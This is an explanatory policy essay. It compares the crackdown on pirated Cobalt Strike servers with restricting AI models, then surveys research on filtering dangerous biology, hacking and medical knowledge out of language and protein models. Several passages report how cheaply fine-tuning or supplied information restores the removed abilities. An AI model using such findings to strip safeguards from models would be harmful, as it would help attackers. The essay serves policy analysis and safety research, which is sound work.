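Companies use a program called Cobalt Strike to test their defences by simulating an attack. Its owner, Fortra, sells it under licence, but criminals have long used pirated copies to control computers they have broken into. It is a good comparison for AI because it is a copyable file with both legitimate and criminal uses, and nobody can recall the pirated versions.

In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health industry, began a joint campaign against these copies. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) gives the aim as removing unauthorised copies wherever criminals were hosting them. A federal court in New York allowed the three organisations to act against the servers that criminals used to run their attacks. They could ask internet companies to take these servers offline, which cut the criminals' connection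 to their victims' computers.

Police joined in through an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency. Investigators reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and the providers took down 593 of them within a week, according to Fortra's *Europol Coordinates Global Action Against Criminal Abuse of Cobalt Strike*. In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* adds that the partners had seized more than 200 web domains. The average time between finding a server and shutting it down was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

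The 80 per cent figure comes from Fortra, which benefits from the impression that its product is under control. Outside sources also report a decline but differ on its size. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2024* (2024) reported a 41 per cent fall in misuse in six months, but Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found only a slight decline in detections of Cobalt Strike during 2025. The program still accounted for more than half of the control servers that Recorded Future linked to security-testing tools. That share was down from about two thirds in 2024, partly because the company had started tracking more tools.

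A much larger fall followed in 2026. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan - Jun 2026* counted the servers criminals were using to control infected computers.

| Control servers found | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 3,451 | 1,110 | −68% |
| Sliver | 1,904 | 3,008 | +58% |
| Havoc | 515 | 357 | −31% |
| All types of malware | 21,425 | 14,952 | −30% |

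Sliver and Havoc are free, open-source tools that do much the same job as Cobalt Strike. The combined figure for the three fell by 24 per cent, less than the fall for malware in general. This is consistent with criminals switching from Cobalt Strike to Sliver, although Spamhaus does not know how much of the change came from enforcement and how much from criminals' changing preferences. If many criminals did switch, the campaign prevented fewer attacks than the fall in Cobalt Strike suggests. It may still have done some good by forcing them to learn a new tool.

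A restriction on an AI model would have the same weakness. Its benefit depends on how much better the restricted model is than the best alternative that criminals can freely use. A government would achieve little by removing one stripped model from every cloud provider if an equally good one remained available.

The campaign also depended on pirated copies of Cobalt Strike having to communicate over the internet, which let investigators find them. A website that offers a stripped model is similarly visible, but a model running on someone's own computer may never communicate over the internet. Even visible servers can be hard to shut down if the hosting company does not cooperate. Spamhaus found 931 new control servers at the hosting company Stark Industries. It says experts widely believe the company is run by and for criminals and hackers linked to Russia.

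The Cobalt Strike campaign therefore gives some support for restricting hosted services, as long as the authorities keep up the effort. It gives almost none for banning private possession, because the partners reduced criminal use by attacking the servers, without having to find and punish everyone who had a copy.

### Removing dangerous abilities from general models

The Dutch could separate the markets for cannabis and heroin because a shop can sell one drug without the other. An AI developer who wants to separate safe abilities from dangerous ones has to remove some knowledge from a model while keeping the rest.

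Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data before publishing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent. The removal doubled the model's failure rate but left more than four fifths of its improvement over Kimi K3, so a criminal who upgraded would still get a much better hacking tool.

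One probable reason is that hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot was trying to improve. Timing may also have mattered. Maier (2026) infers in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built the model on the same base as Kimi K3 and changed mainly the later stages of training. If so, the base model already contained much knowledge of software before Moonshot began leaving material out of the training.

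Biology looks easier to separate from a model's other abilities, because a model can write letters and software without knowing any virology. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Their stricter filter removed documents with at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. The resulting models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, but their other abilities did not suffer.

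The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing information. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than models with safeguards added after training. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. None of the defences tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied information.

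Resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is only a small financial barrier. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that this much fine-tuning costs about $50 in rented computing. The estimate assumes the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to train a model, and those requirements may be a bigger obstacle than the money.

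Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models trained on proteins instead of text. Biologists use such models to predict how mutations change a protein, and someone could misuse them to help design a more dangerous virus. They trained models of different sizes without any viral proteins. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, filtering clearly reduced the models' ability to predict the effects of mutations in viral proteins but had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost abilities for at most about $80.

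The effect of filtering also varied greatly between viruses. Most of the loss concerned retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Filtering made almost no difference across nine tests on the family that includes influenza, a more obvious pandemic threat. A regulator who saw only the average result could easily think a model was safer than it was.

Other methods may make dangerous knowledge harder to restore. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from training data instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. Filtering whole documents was less effective, equivalent to training with about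 1/30 of the computation. Both methods worked better as the models grew, which is encouraging because leading models are hundreds of times larger.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went further by training a model to become worse at medicine while it learned everything else. The 1-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up as a model protected only by filtering. If the same multiple applied to the $50 estimate, restoring the knowledge would cost about $1,000. The two experiments are too different for this to be more than a rough guide, but that cost might discourage a curious teenager, while it would be a trivial expense for a group planning a biological attack.

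Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that may be the closest equivalent to the Dutch policy. During training, a developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model, and can then cut that part out. The developer could publish the reduced version and give only trusted researchers access to the complete one. This would preserve more legitimate uses than deleting the knowledge. But the complete version would have to stay on the developer's servers to avoid a leak like that of Meta's first LLaMA model.
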